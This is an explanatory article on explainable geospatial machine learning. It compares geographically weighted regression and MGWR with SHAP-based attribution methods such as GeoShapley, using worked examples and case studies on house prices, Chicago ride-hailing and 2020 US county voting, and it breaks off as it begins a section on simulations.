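# Explainable Geospatial AI in Urban Analytics and What Explanation Methods Reveal About Spatial Models

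## Spatial models and three ways to explain them

Explainable geospatial AI combines machine-learning models that make predictions about places with methods that identify what drives those predictions. In urban analytics, the quantitative study of cities, the models typically predict house prices, travel demand, crime or traffic, and the data include coordinates, addresses or district boundaries. Because each prediction is tied to a location, an analyst can map the explanations and see whether they differ between districts.

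An ordinary regression on a city's house sales estimates one price for an extra bedroom and applies it to every address. In *Geographically Weighted Regression* (1996), Brunsdon, Fotheringham and Charlton doubted that a single estimate was adequate. An extra bedroom may add a good deal to the price in a neighbourhood full of families with children, and much less among single people or elderly couples, some of whom might see the extra space as a drawback. Brunsdon, Fotheringham and Charlton added in *Some Notes on Parametric Significance Tests for Geographically Weighted Regression* (1999) that demand for large houses may also be high near good schools, and that a garage may fetch an unusual premium in a city whose old housing stock has few of them.

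### Similar neighbours and changing relationships

Two properties of spatial data matter here, and people often confuse them. Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. It concerns a single variable, and its usual measure is Moran's I:

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

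Here $x_i$ is the value at place $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average over all $n$ places, and $w_{ij}$ is a weight that shows whether $i$ and $j$ are neighbours (in the simplest version, 1 if they are and 0 if not). A pair of neighbours raises the index if both values are above the average or both are below it, and lowers the index if they are on opposite sides. With no autocorrelation, the expected value is $-1/(n-1)$, which is close to zero for a large map. Wu and Kemp (2019), in *Global Measures of Spatial Association*, computed the index for poverty rates in Ohio's counties, counting those with a common border as neighbours. They got 0.344, which means that poor counties tend to border other poor counties, though there are many exceptions.

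Spatial non-stationarity, sometimes called spatial heterogeneity of relationships, means that the relationship between two variables differs from place to place. A city can have either property without the other. For example, large, expensive houses may cluster in the suburbs even though each extra square metre adds the same amount to the price everywhere. Conversely, an extra bedroom may add a different amount in the north of a city than in the south, even if bedroom counts are scattered at random.

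The two are hard to distinguish in real data, as a small example in the 1999 paper shows. Suppose a regression over a whole region gives $y = 1.5 + 2x$, but the true slope is 2.5 in one part and 1.5 in the other. At $x = 10$, the regression predicts 21.5 everywhere. The actual values are 26.5 in the first part, where the model is 5 too low, and 16.5 in the second, where it is 5 too high. These errors are strongly autocorrelated only because the slope varies across the map. An analyst who sees such clusters knows that the model is missing something, but an unrecorded variable that clusters in space, such as a view of a park, would also produce them.

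Harris (2019) found this difficulty in *A Simulation Study on Specifying a Regression Model for Spatial Data*, which generated artificial data on the map of Georgia's 159 counties under four known processes, with a hundred data sets for each. The slopes were either constant or varying, and the errors were either random or autocorrelated. Harris designed each process to favour one of three regressions: an ordinary one, one with autocorrelated errors, and one with varying slopes. The two spatial effects were nevertheless so interrelated that choosing between the regressions remained an identification problem, and Harris concluded that much of the decision has to be based on knowledge of the data and the question.

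### A regression at every location

The regression with varying slopes in that comparison was geographically weighted regression (GWR). It keeps the form of an ordinary linear regression and lets every coefficient depend on position:

$$y_i = b_0(u_i, v_i) + \sum_{k} b_k(u_i, v_i)\,x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

The outcome $y_i$ might be the price of house $i$ at coordinates $(u_i, v_i)$. The $x_{ik}$ are the house's recorded features, $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error, and each $b_k(u_i, v_i)$ is a spatially varying coefficient, a slope that can differ from one location to another. If every $b_k$ is constant over the map, the equation is an ordinary regression.

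An analyst usually has one sale per address, and nobody can fit a line through one point. GWR gets round this by borrowing data from nearby. To estimate the coefficients at a location $(u, v)$, it runs a regression on the surrounding sales and gives near ones more weight than far ones. The estimate is the set of coefficients that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\hat{b}(u,v) = \left(X^{T} W(u,v)\, X\right)^{-1} X^{T} W(u,v)\, y$$

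Here, $X$ is the table of features with a column of ones for the intercept, $y$ is the list of prices, and $W(u,v)$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights given to each sale in the fit at $(u,v)$. The procedure solves again at each location with new weights, which produces one map per coefficient.

A kernel is a formula that turns distance into weight. A common choice, the bisquare kernel, gives a sale at distance $d$ the weight $(1 - d^2/b^2)^2$ when $d$ is smaller than the bandwidth $b$, and zero otherwise. A sale at half the bandwidth gets a weight of 0.56. The bandwidth can be a fixed distance or the distance that takes in a fixed number of nearest neighbours, which is longer where data are sparse.

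Brunsdon and colleagues tried GWR in 1999 on 82 house sales around Deal, on the Kent coast in England, with floor area as the only feature. An ordinary regression was off by about £11,000 on average, compared with an average sale price of around £55,000, and its errors clustered. They then fitted GWR with a bell-shaped kernel and a bandwidth of 400 metres. With these settings, a sale 400 metres away counts 37 percent as much as one next door, and a sale 800 metres away counts less than 2 percent as much. Both the intercept and the value of floor space rose towards Walmer, in the south, and near the two railway stations, although the model had no variable for distance to a station. They presented the link to the stations as exploratory, which seems right because each local regression uses a small part of an already small sample.

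GWR results depend heavily on the bandwidth. A very large bandwidth gives all sales nearly equal weight, so the maps become nearly uniform and the estimates approach those of ordinary regression. As the bandwidth shrinks, each estimate depends on fewer sales and becomes noisier. Sachdeva and Fotheringham (2020), in *The Geographically Weighted Regression Framework*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, because distant data may come from a different relationship, while scarce data leave the local one uncertain. The 1996 paper chooses the bandwidth by leaving each observation out when predicting it, because otherwise a window that contains only house $i$ would reproduce that house's price perfectly. Newer software mostly minimises the corrected Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity.

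Even with a good bandwidth, the slopes on a GWR map will differ from place to place when the true slope is constant, because each is estimated from a different sample. One check is to shuffle the observations over the map many times, refit GWR after each shuffle, and compare the variation in the slopes with that in the original fit. Oshan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *MGWR*, ran this check on a model of the share of graduates in Georgia's counties, with a window of 50 counties. Over a thousand shuffles, the slopes for the foreign-born share and the Black share of the population varied more than chance would explain (p-values of 0.03 and 0.04), but the slope for the rural share did not (0.14). A map of the rural slope would show just as many colours as the other two, even though the true slope could be constant.

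GWR also has a restriction built into it, which is that all variables share one bandwidth. The effect of a school's reputation may change within a few streets while the effect of floor area holds across the whole city. Multiscale GWR (MGWR), which Fotheringham, Yang and Kang (2017) introduced in *Multiscale Geographically Weighted Regression (MGWR)*, gives each variable its own neighbourhood size. The equation looks the same, except that each coefficient now carries a bandwidth of its own:

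$$y_i = \sum_{k} b_{k,\,\mathrm{bw}_k}(u_i, v_i)\,x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

The sum includes the intercept, with $x_{i0} = 1$. Solving for everything in one step no longer works, so the software estimates the terms one at a time, in repeated rounds. It holds all terms but one fixed, fits a one-variable GWR to the part of the outcome they leave unexplained, using the best bandwidth for that fit, and moves on to the next variable. It stops when another round changes almost nothing. Before fitting, the analyst puts all variables on a common scale, since otherwise the bandwidths would partly reflect units of measurement.

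Oshan and colleagues applied MGWR to the logged prices of 2,203 Airbnb listings in Prenzlauer Berg, a neighbourhood of Berlin. The bandwidths, measured in numbers of nearest listings, were 191 for the intercept, 1,279 for the review score, 79 for the number of guests a flat can take and 2,200 for bathrooms. So the price of a bathroom was practically the same throughout the neighbourhood, while the price of room for another guest changed over short distances. The fitted model used the equivalent of about 74 free parameters for the guest slope and 1.4 for the bathroom slope. Plain GWR uses one bandwidth for all variables, which would have fallen somewhere in between, too coarse for guests and too fine for bathrooms.

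The varying intercept, called the location effect here, is the part of a prediction that comes from position alone, with all recorded features held equal. Researchers disagree about what it represents. Fotheringham, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Spatial Context*, attribute it to things about a place that nobody can measure, such as its values, beliefs and norms, and treat the varying slopes as differences in how people respond to the same conditions. They also report the sceptics' view that "spatial context" is a catch-all for variables the analyst left out. The equation cannot be used to settle the disagreement, because the intercept would include the effects of both an unmeasurable norm and an unmeasured park.

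GWR and MGWR also fit a straight line at each location, which is a further weakness when the true relationship is curved. Suppose each additional square metre adds slightly less to a house's price than the one before, following the same curve across the city, and large houses cluster in the suburbs. The local lines will then be flatter in the suburbs than in the centre, and the map of coefficients will appear to show non-stationarity even though the relationship between size and price is the same everywhere.

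### How location enters a machine-learning model

Much of the appeal of machine-learning models for spatial data is that they can fit curves and combinations of variables without anyone specifying them in advance. XGBoost, a widely used example, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which sorts observations by a series of yes-or-no splits. These models have no coefficient $b_k(u,v)$, so location has to be included another way.

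The simplest way to include location in a model is to add the coordinates as two more columns in the table. A decision tree might first split on latitude, roughly along a river, and then split on the number of bedrooms separately on each side. If the bedroom split changes the predicted price by different amounts on the two sides, the model contains a relationship that varies over space, even though no one specified it as a coefficient.

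Analysts also feed in features that they derive from the coordinates. Li (2023), in *GeoShapley*, lists several kinds: distances to fixed points, Moran eigenvectors (map patterns, from broad gradients to fine patchwork, calculated from the table of neighbours) and encodings that turn a position into a long string of numbers. Such inputs often raise accuracy, but each is close to meaningless on its own, so Li proposes explaining all the location inputs together.

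Some models take a graph of neighbours as input instead of positions. In a graph neural network, places such as street segments are nodes, and each prediction combines a node's own features with those of connected nodes. Researchers can also train a separate model for each place on the data around it, as in GWR, but with decision trees instead of linear regressions.

The choice limits what any later explanation can find. If a model has no location inputs, no method can attribute any of the price to location. Location's effect on the price will instead appear as an effect of features that cluster in space, such as neighbourhood income.

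### Coefficients, attributions and surrogates

Explanations of spatial models fall into three families. The oldest uses coefficients read directly from the model. A GWR model makes predictions by multiplying its inputs by its slopes and adding the results, so the slopes explain its predictions without a separate method.

A model made of a thousand trees has no such slopes, so analysts mostly use feature attribution, which scores how much each input moved one prediction away from a baseline. Most attribution methods change the model's inputs and record how the output changes. Explainers for graph neural networks do something similar with the graph's connections.

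A surrogate model is a simple model that an analyst fits to a complex model's outputs and then interprets in its place. It might be a short decision tree for the whole city or, as in LIME, a small linear regression fitted around a single observation. The surrogate is trained on predictions rather than observed prices, so it approximates the complex model. Its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces that model's outputs, is the first thing to check.

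Other authors classify the methods differently. Li (2025), in *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, separates methods that belong to one type of model from methods that work on any. Li also separates global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, from local ones, which concern single predictions. Local explanations are the ones that can be mapped. Song, Biljecki and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAI*, use a broader scheme with four classes. Two of them, explanation built into the model and explanation extracted after training, roughly match the categories above. The other two are visual interfaces and the use of expert knowledge about the setting. Their examples of interfaces include maps of urban heat risk, which show a model's predictions. These maps are useful to planners but don't give reasons for the predictions, so they are explanations only in a loose sense.

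The field grew out of two lines of research. In geography, Emilio Casetti's expansion method of 1972 let regression slopes follow a preset trend across a map, GWR dropped the preset trend in 1996, and MGWR followed in 2017. The other line began in 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used his solution to explain single predictions in 2014, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee turned it into the method and software called SHAP in 2017. The review *Geospatial XAI* (2023) found 30 relevant studies as of March 2023, the earliest from 2020, and SHAP was by far the most common technique. About three quarters of the studies used explanations to discover something about the world, which is more demanding than using them to check or improve a model.

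### Shapley values for one house

SHAP treats a prediction as the outcome of a game in which the model's inputs are the players. Each player receives its Shapley value, its contribution to the outcome averaged over all the orders in which the players could join:

$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{j\}} \frac{s!\,(p-s-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

Here $M$ is the set of all $p$ players, $S$ is any group that does not include player $j$, $s$ is its size, and $f(S)$ is the outcome when only the members of $S$ take part. The term in brackets is the amount $j$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $j$.

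Take a model that predicts the price of one house from its size and its location. The predictions for the four possible groups, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Features that take part | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 400 |
| Size alone | 450 |
| Location alone | 480 |
| Size and location | 570 |

There are two orders. If size joins first, it raises the prediction from 400 to 450, a contribution of 50, and location then adds 120. If location joins first, it adds 80, and size then adds 90. Averaging gives

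$$\varphi_{\text{size}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(50 + 90) = 70, \qquad \varphi_{\text{location}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(80 + 120) = 100$$

Together they make 170, exactly the gap between the baseline of 400 and the prediction of 570.

Size is worth 50 on its own and 90 once the location is in play. The difference is the interaction between the two:

$$570 - 450 - 480 + 400 = 40$$

This 40 is another form of the bedroom question. It is a location interaction, the part of a feature's contribution that depends on where the house is. Ordinary Shapley values hide it by splitting it equally between size and location, so size gets 70 (50 plus 20) and location gets 100 (80 plus 20). TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for tree models, can show the two halves separately. GeoShapley, a form of SHAP that treats all location inputs as one player, reports the whole interaction as a separate term.

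With more players, there are more possible orders of joining, and the weights become uneven. Li works through a game with three players, A, B and C, who earn 5, 10 and 100 alone. A and B together earn 5, A and C earn 120, B and C earn 140, and all three earn 150. A's contribution has weight one third when A comes first or last, and one sixth for each of the two ways of coming second: $5/3 - 5/6 + 20/6 + 10/3 = 7.5$. B gets 20 and C gets 122.5, so the shares add up to 150. Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, players with identical contributions must get identical shares, a player who never adds anything must get nothing, and the shares for two games combined must be the sums of the shares in each. Computing the shares exactly can take a lot of work, since $p$ players form $2^p$ groups. Fifteen features make 32,768 groups, so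 the software for general models estimates the values from a sample of groups, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees to reduce the computation.

A player can sit out a game, but most models cannot make a prediction with the location column left blank. SHAP therefore replaces the values of features treated as absent with values from background data, a set of reference observations. In the example, 450 is the average prediction for a house of this size in the locations of the reference houses. The contributions depend on which reference houses the analyst chooses. If they all come from the house's own street, with the same spread of sizes as before, the baseline becomes 480, location contributes nothing, and size contributes 90. These numbers and the original ones are both correct, but the new ones compare the house with its neighbours instead of with the city.

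Shapley values also differ from slopes, and confusing the two can lead to serious misreadings of a map. Li illustrates this with the rule $y = 3 + 2x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 4, so its average is 2. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is $2(x_1 - 2)$, which gives +2 for an observation with $x_1 = 3$ and −2 for one with $x_1 = 1$, although the slope is 2 in both cases. Suppose $x_1$ is house size and large houses cluster in the north. A map of the Shapley values will be positive in the north and negative in the south, and a reader used to GWR maps will see a relationship that changes sign across the city, when the map shows only the spatial autocorrelation of house sizes. Li points out in the 2025 chapter that the sign can also mislead in the other direction, because a place with a below-average amount of a feature that lowers the outcome gets a positive value.

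### Explaining a model and explaining a city

Suppose an analyst has done all this carefully and reports that size adds 90,000 dollars to the price of this house in its actual location and would add only 50,000 in a typical one. This finding could be interpreted as any of three claims, and evidence for one of them gives little support to the others.

An explanation could be a claim about how much each input changes the model's output. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by running the model. Exact Shapley values are correct by construction, given their background data. Sampled values have some error, and a surrogate's explanation is accurate only to the extent that the surrogate matches the original model.

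An explanation could instead be a claim about the data-generating process, the true rule that produced the prices. Li says that explanation methods describe "model behavior but not the true data-generating processes", and advises against using them on a model that predicts poorly. Even when a model predicts well, its explanation may not match the true process. When two features are correlated, as floor area and number of rooms are, a random forest (an average over many independently grown trees) tends to divide the importance between them, while XGBoost may give most of it to one. The two models can be equally accurate and the two explanations equally faithful to their models, but they cannot both be right about how buyers set prices. Li recommends retraining the model on many resampled versions of the data to get an interval around each score. The interval shows how much the score depends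 on the particular sample, but it will not reveal a missing variable, because every retrained model lacks that variable too. Researchers can compare an explanation directly with the true rule only in a simulation, where they wrote the rule themselves.

Or it could be a causal claim that an owner who enlarges the house will gain accordingly. Large houses in this district may also have better kitchens or quieter streets, in which case part of the 90,000 is due to those. Li cites a 2020 argument by Dominik Janzing and colleagues that Shapley values have a causal reading, because the calculation sets inputs by hand and so breaks their usual dependence on one another. That argument holds only for the model, since the calculation changes the model's inputs and not the actual houses.

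Geographers have begun to work on the causal problem directly. The tutorial collection *GWR and MGWR* follows a 2026 study by Li and Fotheringham on how hidden features of places distort spatially varying coefficients. In its simulation of 225 places over three periods, following the same places through time removes the distortion. The method compares each place with itself, which removes the effect of permanent features but not of hidden features that change between periods, such as a new railway station.

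## Feature attribution beside local regression in Chicago and the 2020 US election

GWR and MGWR can show how a slope changes across a map, but they fit only linear relationships. XGBoost can fit curves but doesn't produce slopes to map, so in 2022 Li tested whether SHAP could provide effects to map instead. Li gave XGBoost the coordinates of each place along with its other features, explained the predictions with TreeSHAP, and compared the resulting effects with those of two established spatial regressions.

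Li's real-world example was ride-hailing in 795 Chicago census tracts (small statistical districts), with the logarithm of the number of trips as the outcome. Mohammadi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Geo-SMILE*, reuse these data and list the nine predictors: average trip distance, the proportion of trips shared by strangers, the shares of residents who are white, who are aged 18 to 34 and who have a bachelor's degree, the share of households without a car, population density, road density and the mix of job types. Their own XGBoost model explained 79 percent of the variation in 159 held-out tracts. Its average error was 0.603 in log trips, so if the logarithms are natural, a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.8.

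Nobody knows the true slopes in Chicago, so the evidence that the method works came from simulations. One of Li's two benchmarks was MGWR. The other was the spatial lag model, in which the outcome at each place depends partly on the outcomes of its neighbours:

$$y_i = \rho \sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j + \sum_k b_k x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

The slopes $b_k$ are the same everywhere here, and $\rho$ is the strength of the neighbours' influence. The neighbours' term usually changes smoothly over the map, so a tree model can approximate it from coordinates alone. Li found that XGBoost with SHAP recovered effects very similar to those of both regressions. This method doesn't recover $\rho$, though. The attributions show where location raises or lowers the prediction, but an unrecorded variable that clusters in space could produce the same pattern without any influence between neighbours.

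### From interaction values to a map

The Chicago model's nine predictors and two coordinates are the eleven players in the Shapley calculation. To find the prediction for a subset of them, TreeSHAP follows a tract down each tree. At a split on an input in the subset, it takes the tract's own branch. At a split on any other input, it follows both branches and averages their predictions, weighted by the share of training observations that went each way. Suppose a tree splits only on latitude, with a quarter of the training tracts in the north, and predicts 4 there and 2 in the south. If the subset excludes latitude, the tree's prediction is $0.25 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 2 = 2.5$.

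TreeSHAP can also calculate what two inputs, $i$ and $j$, add together beyond what they add separately. Let $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ be this extra amount when a group $S$ of other players already takes part. It is the calculation that gave 40 for the house in the previous section: the prediction with both inputs, minus the two predictions with only one of them, plus the prediction with neither. TreeSHAP averages it over all such groups and halves the result:

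$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{S} \frac{\Delta_{ij}(S)}{(p-1)\binom{p-2}{s}}$$

The denominator gives every group size $s$ the same total weight. The one half in front splits the interaction equally between $\varphi_{ij}$ and $\varphi_{ji}$. Subtracting an input's half of each of its interactions from its Shapley value leaves its main effect, $\varphi_{jj}$.

For each tract, this produces a table with eleven rows and eleven columns, which an analyst can turn into maps by adding up the right cells. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two coordinates. The location effect is the sum of all cells that involve only coordinates:

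$$\text{location effect} = \varphi_{uu} + \varphi_{vv} + 2\varphi_{uv}$$

A map of it corresponds to the varying intercept in GWR. For a predictor $j$, the analyst adds the main effect, which is the same function of $j$ everywhere, and the two interactions with the coordinates:

$$c_j = \varphi_{jj} + 2\varphi_{uj} + 2\varphi_{vj}$$

This is the predictor's full contribution, including its interaction with location. It contains the local slope, but extracting the slope takes another step.

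### Why a contribution is not a slope

Suppose that one feature $x$ enters a model as $bx$, where the slope $b$ depends on location, and treat location as a single player for now. If $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{x}$ are averages over the background data, the Shapley calculation gives

$$\text{main effect} = \bar{b}\,(x - \bar{x}), \qquad \text{location interaction} = (b - \bar{b})(x - \bar{x})$$

and their sum is $b\,(x - \bar{x})$, the local slope times the feature's distance from its mean. (If slope and feature are correlated across the map, a constant moves between the two terms, but it cancels in the sum.)

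Here are three invented tracts in a city where young adults make up 20 percent of the average tract:

| Tract | Young adults | Distance from mean | Local slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| C | 10% | −10 | 0.09 | −0.9 |

On a map of contributions, A and B would have the same colour, although the slope in B is three times as steep. B and C would have opposite colours even though their slopes are identical, as in the house-size example in the previous section.

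Dividing each contribution by the distance from the mean recovers the slopes exactly in this example, but it works badly for tracts close to the mean. With a slope of 0.09, a tract with 20.5 percent young adults, half a point above the mean, should have a contribution of 0.045. If the model is off by 0.05 in either direction, the estimated slope can be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.19. Li instead estimates the slopes with a single-variable GWR, which regresses the contributions on the feature's values around each location. The result depends on a bandwidth, as in any GWR, and Li calls these slopes exploratory because they no longer have the guarantees of Shapley values.

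The location effect needs similar care because, in the model above, it is $(b - \bar{b})\,\bar{x}$, which contains some of the varying slope. SHAP compares places at average feature values, while the GWR intercept is the prediction where every feature equals zero. If the analyst first standardises the features to mean zero, as is usual for MGWR, the extra term disappears and the maps of the location effect and the intercept are comparable.

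Ordinary SHAP values, without the interaction table, distort the slopes in a predictable way. They give the feature only half of its location interaction, so the feature's attribution is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b + \bar{b})(x - \bar{x})$$

up to a constant. The slope in this expression is halfway between the local one and the citywide average. If the average slope is 0.05, tract A appears to have a slope of 0.04 instead of 0.03, and tract B has 0.07 instead of 0.09. An analyst who estimates local slopes from ordinary SHAP values will therefore find about half of the spatial variation in the model.

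Mohammad Vahidnia's spatially adjusted SHAP (SA-SHAP), from the 2026 paper *From Local to Global XAI*, assigns each predictor's interaction with location entirely to that predictor. For the house in the previous section, size receives the whole interaction of 40, so its share rises from 70 to 90 and location's falls from 100 to 80. GWR makes the same division because it multiplies each predictor by its local slope, which credits all variation in the slope to the predictor. Vahidnia tested SA-SHAP on Li's Chicago tracts, and Mohammadi and Aslansefat report that it matched the MGWR coefficients.

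Comparing slopes is a much stricter test of such a match than comparing contributions, because two sets of contributions for the same tracts share the factor $x - \bar{x}$. The title of Vahidnia's paper refers to local regression *contributions*. The contributions in the table are 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9, and a model with a constant slope of 0.05 would give 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The two sets have a correlation of 0.87, even though the second model's slope is the same everywhere.

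SHAP values also depend on the average they are measured against. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*, studied flood resilience in 779 communities after the Beijing rainstorm of July 2023. They fitted a random forest around each community, giving nearby communities more weight, and argue that standard TreeSHAP doesn't suit such a model because its branch averages ignore the weights. Their version sensibly uses the same weights in the averages, so it compares each community with its surroundings. They also found that the SHAP values had 66.2 percent less spatial autocorrelation than the predictors, and they infer that resilience depends less on how many resources a community has than on how those resources interact locally. But some of this drop in autocorrelation is to be expected from the method. If a feature rises steadily across a city, subtracting its local mean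 removes most of the trend, so the contributions lose autocorrelation even if the feature's effect is the same everywhere.

### Two faults of ordinary SHAP, and a simple remedy

Li identifies two faults in applying standard SHAP to spatial data. The first is that it treats latitude and longitude as separate features, although neither means much alone. For example, a model might add $60,000 to the price of large houses in one corner of a city, a premium that appears only when latitude, longitude and size are all included. Standard SHAP assigns $20,000 to each of the three, so location gets $40,000 and size gets $20,000 only because location takes up two columns in the table. If location were a single feature, location and size would each get $30,000.

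The interaction table reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the same example, the cells for the location interaction add up to the correct 60, but the location effect is 10 and the main effect of size is −10, when both should be zero. On a map, the 10 would look like a small premium for the corner itself.

Adding more location columns makes location's share of the credit even more arbitrary. If the premium required six location columns and size, ordinary SHAP would give location six sevenths of it. Yet the extra columns may improve the model's predictions very little. *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* (2025) cites a random forest for house prices in Fairfax, Virginia, whose R² (the share of variation explained) on test data was 0.855 without location, 0.883 with coordinates and 0.887 with Moran eigenvectors. GeoShapley avoids the problem by treating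 location as a single player.

The second fault is that the standard software calculates interaction values only for tree models. The formula would also work for a neural network, since it needs only a prediction for each group of players. But the number of groups doubles with each added player, and TreeSHAP's shortcut relies on the structure of trees. When Li wrote the GeoShapley paper, no tool estimated these interactions for models in general.

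A simple remedy is to add up the SHAP values of all geographic features. This requires no interaction values, so it works for any model. *Geographic Components*, a guide to the R package shapviz for plotting SHAP values, demonstrates the method on about 14,000 houses sold in Miami-Dade County in 2016. An XGBoost model predicts the logarithm of the price from latitude, longitude, living area, plot size, building quality and age. The guide maps the sum of the SHAP values for latitude and longitude, where a sum of 0.1 means a price about 10 percent above average.

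The sum gives a reasonable impression of price levels, but it still includes part of the location interactions. In the corner premium example, the sum would be 40 whether or not the analyst adds the two coordinates together afterwards. Two houses of different sizes on the same street can have different location sums, and according to the guide, the map does not show this dependence on size.

The guide's solution is to change the model. It adds distances to the centre, the ocean, the railway and the highway, and constrains XGBoost so that geographic features may interact only with one another. The prediction then becomes a function of location plus a separate function of each other feature:

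$$f = g(\text{location}) + \sum_j h_j(x_j)$$

In such a model, the location attributions add up to $g$ minus its average, however many columns describe the location. This removes the counting problem, but the model can no longer represent an extra bedroom being worth more in one district than in another. The constrained model therefore works well for mapping price levels but cannot be used to look for non-stationarity. It is also a useful check on maps of location interactions, which deserve little weight if removing the constraint does not improve predictions for new houses.

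### Voting in 3,108 counties

In the 2025 chapter, Li compared the two approaches on the 2020 presidential election. The outcome was the Democratic share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties in the contiguous United States. The seven predictors were the percentages of Black, Hispanic and foreign-born residents, the percentage with a bachelor's degree, population density, median household income and the third-party vote. Li explained the XGBoost model with GeoShapley, which avoids both of the faults above, and retrained the model on 500 resampled data sets to get confidence intervals.

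XGBoost and MGWR both had an R² of 0.933. XGBoost's score came from five-fold cross-validation, which predicts each fifth of the counties with a model trained on the rest. MGWR's was measured on the counties it was fitted to, which is an easier test, so the equal scores somewhat favour XGBoost. Its advantage may be smaller than it looks if the folds were random, because most held-out counties would then have neighbours in the training data.

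The two location effects look similar on the map. With the demographic variables held constant, counties in the South lean Republican, while those on the Pacific coast and in the Midwest and Northeast lean Democratic. In the XGBoost model, location was the third largest contributor on average, after the Black share of the population and the share with a degree, and just ahead of population density.

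Li also compared the local slopes for those three predictors, after smoothing the GeoShapley values with GWR. In both methods, all three are associated with more Democratic votes nationally. For the Black share, both maps show a stronger relationship in the Southeast and parts of the Mountain West, but little or none in Arizona, New Mexico and Colorado, where the Black population is small. The relationship with population density is strongest in the northern central states. The relationship with education is strong across much of the West, Midwest and Northeast, but weak or statistically insignificant in the Dakotas. Li compares these maps by eye and reports no figure for how closely they agree.

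GeoShapley and MGWR differ in how they handle curves. GeoShapley showed that the Democratic vote rises slowly at low levels of education, then faster, and flattens out near the top. The curve for the Black share has a similar S-shape. MGWR fits a straight line in each place, so it turns such a curve into slopes that vary by place, as with the house sizes in the previous section. Even if the curve were the same across the country, MGWR would show a flatter slope in regions with few graduates than in regions with a moderate number, which would look like a regional difference in how voters respond to education.

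This also makes the agreement between the slope maps weaker evidence of non-stationarity. Li's smoothing step uses the main effect and the location interaction together, so the S-curve also affects the GeoShapley slopes. Both sets of maps therefore contain the same curvature, and both come from local linear regressions. A map of the location interaction alone would be more informative. Li's feature ranking does separate the two, and the location interaction was smaller than the main effect for every predictor. Li prefers MGWR when there is good reason to expect spatially varying slopes and formal statistical tests are needed, and machine learning when the form of the relationship is unknown.

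Agreement with GWR is even less independent for some newer models. *SX-GeoTree* (2025) presents a regression tree whose training rewards similar attributions in similar places, using local relationships from GWR to decide which places are similar. Its score for how well the attributions group together roughly doubled compared with the baseline, from 0.09 to 0.19 in Fujian and from 0.05 to 0.10 in Seattle, while accuracy stayed within 0.01 R² of ordinary decision trees. More consistent maps are easier to read, but any resemblance to a GWR map is partly due to GWR's role in training the model.

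### Coordinate attributions and local Moran statistics

Attribution has also been proposed as a measure of spatial autocorrelation itself. Chen (2025), in *Reframing Spatial Dependence as Geographic Feature Attribution*, trained XGBoost to predict a variable from latitude and longitude alone. Chen added the two SHAP values at each point, called the sum SHAP_Geo, and compared its absolute value with the local Moran statistic, which measures how far a place and its neighbours deviate from the average in the same direction:

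$$I_i = \frac{(z_i - \bar{z})\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,(z_j - \bar{z})}{S^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the value at place $i$, and $S^2$ is the variance over the whole map. Chen generated five artificial patterns on a grid of 10,000 points, using the eight nearest points as neighbours. The two measures had a correlation above 0.94 for every pattern. Chen concludes that spatial dependence can be understood as the contribution of location to a prediction.

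Most of that correlation follows from arithmetic. SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so when the coordinates are the only inputs, SHAP_Geo equals this difference, as Chen's formula states. If the model predicts well, $|\text{SHAP\_Geo}|$ is therefore close to $|d|$, where $d = z_i - \bar{z}$ is the deviation of the actual value from the mean. The same would be true of any accurate model, with any method of dividing the total between latitude and longitude.

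On a smooth pattern, the neighbours of a point have nearly the same value as the point itself, so the local Moran statistic is roughly proportional to $d^2$. The experiment then amounts to correlating $|d|$ with $d^2$. For a steady gradient from one side of the map to the other, all values of $|d|$ up to the maximum are equally common, and the correlation is

$$\frac{1/12}{\sqrt{(1/12)(4/45)}} = \sqrt{\frac{15}{16}} \approx 0.968$$

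Chen reports a correlation of 0.9679 for the horizontal pattern. The same calculation gives 0.94 for values with a bell-shaped distribution. Correlations this large would appear without a machine-learning model, as long as the pattern is smooth.

Real data are less smooth, so the result is less predetermined. Chen repeated the comparison for seven variables in 20,640 small areas of California and found correlations ranging from 0.64 for population to 0.88 for median house value. The differences may partly reflect how strongly each variable clusters, because clustering makes neighbours more alike and coordinates more predictive. They may also reflect the shape of each distribution, since a few extreme values can lower the correlation between $|d|$ and $d^2$. One could separate these explanations by checking whether the local Moran statistic correlates more strongly with SHAP_Geo than with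 the plain deviation from the mean.

The two measures also differ on outliers. A cheap house surrounded by expensive ones has a negative local Moran statistic, which analysts use to find such places. The absolute value of SHAP_Geo is never negative, and a model given only the coordinates will tend to predict a high price for that house because its neighbours are expensive.

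## What attribution recovers when the true effects are known

GeoShapley removes both faults of ordinary SHAP by treating location as one player and estimating its interactions for any type of model. Each prediction becomes a sum of four kinds of terms:

$$\hat{y} = \phi_0 + \phi_{GEO} + \sum_j \phi_j + \sum_j \phi_{(GEO,j)}$$

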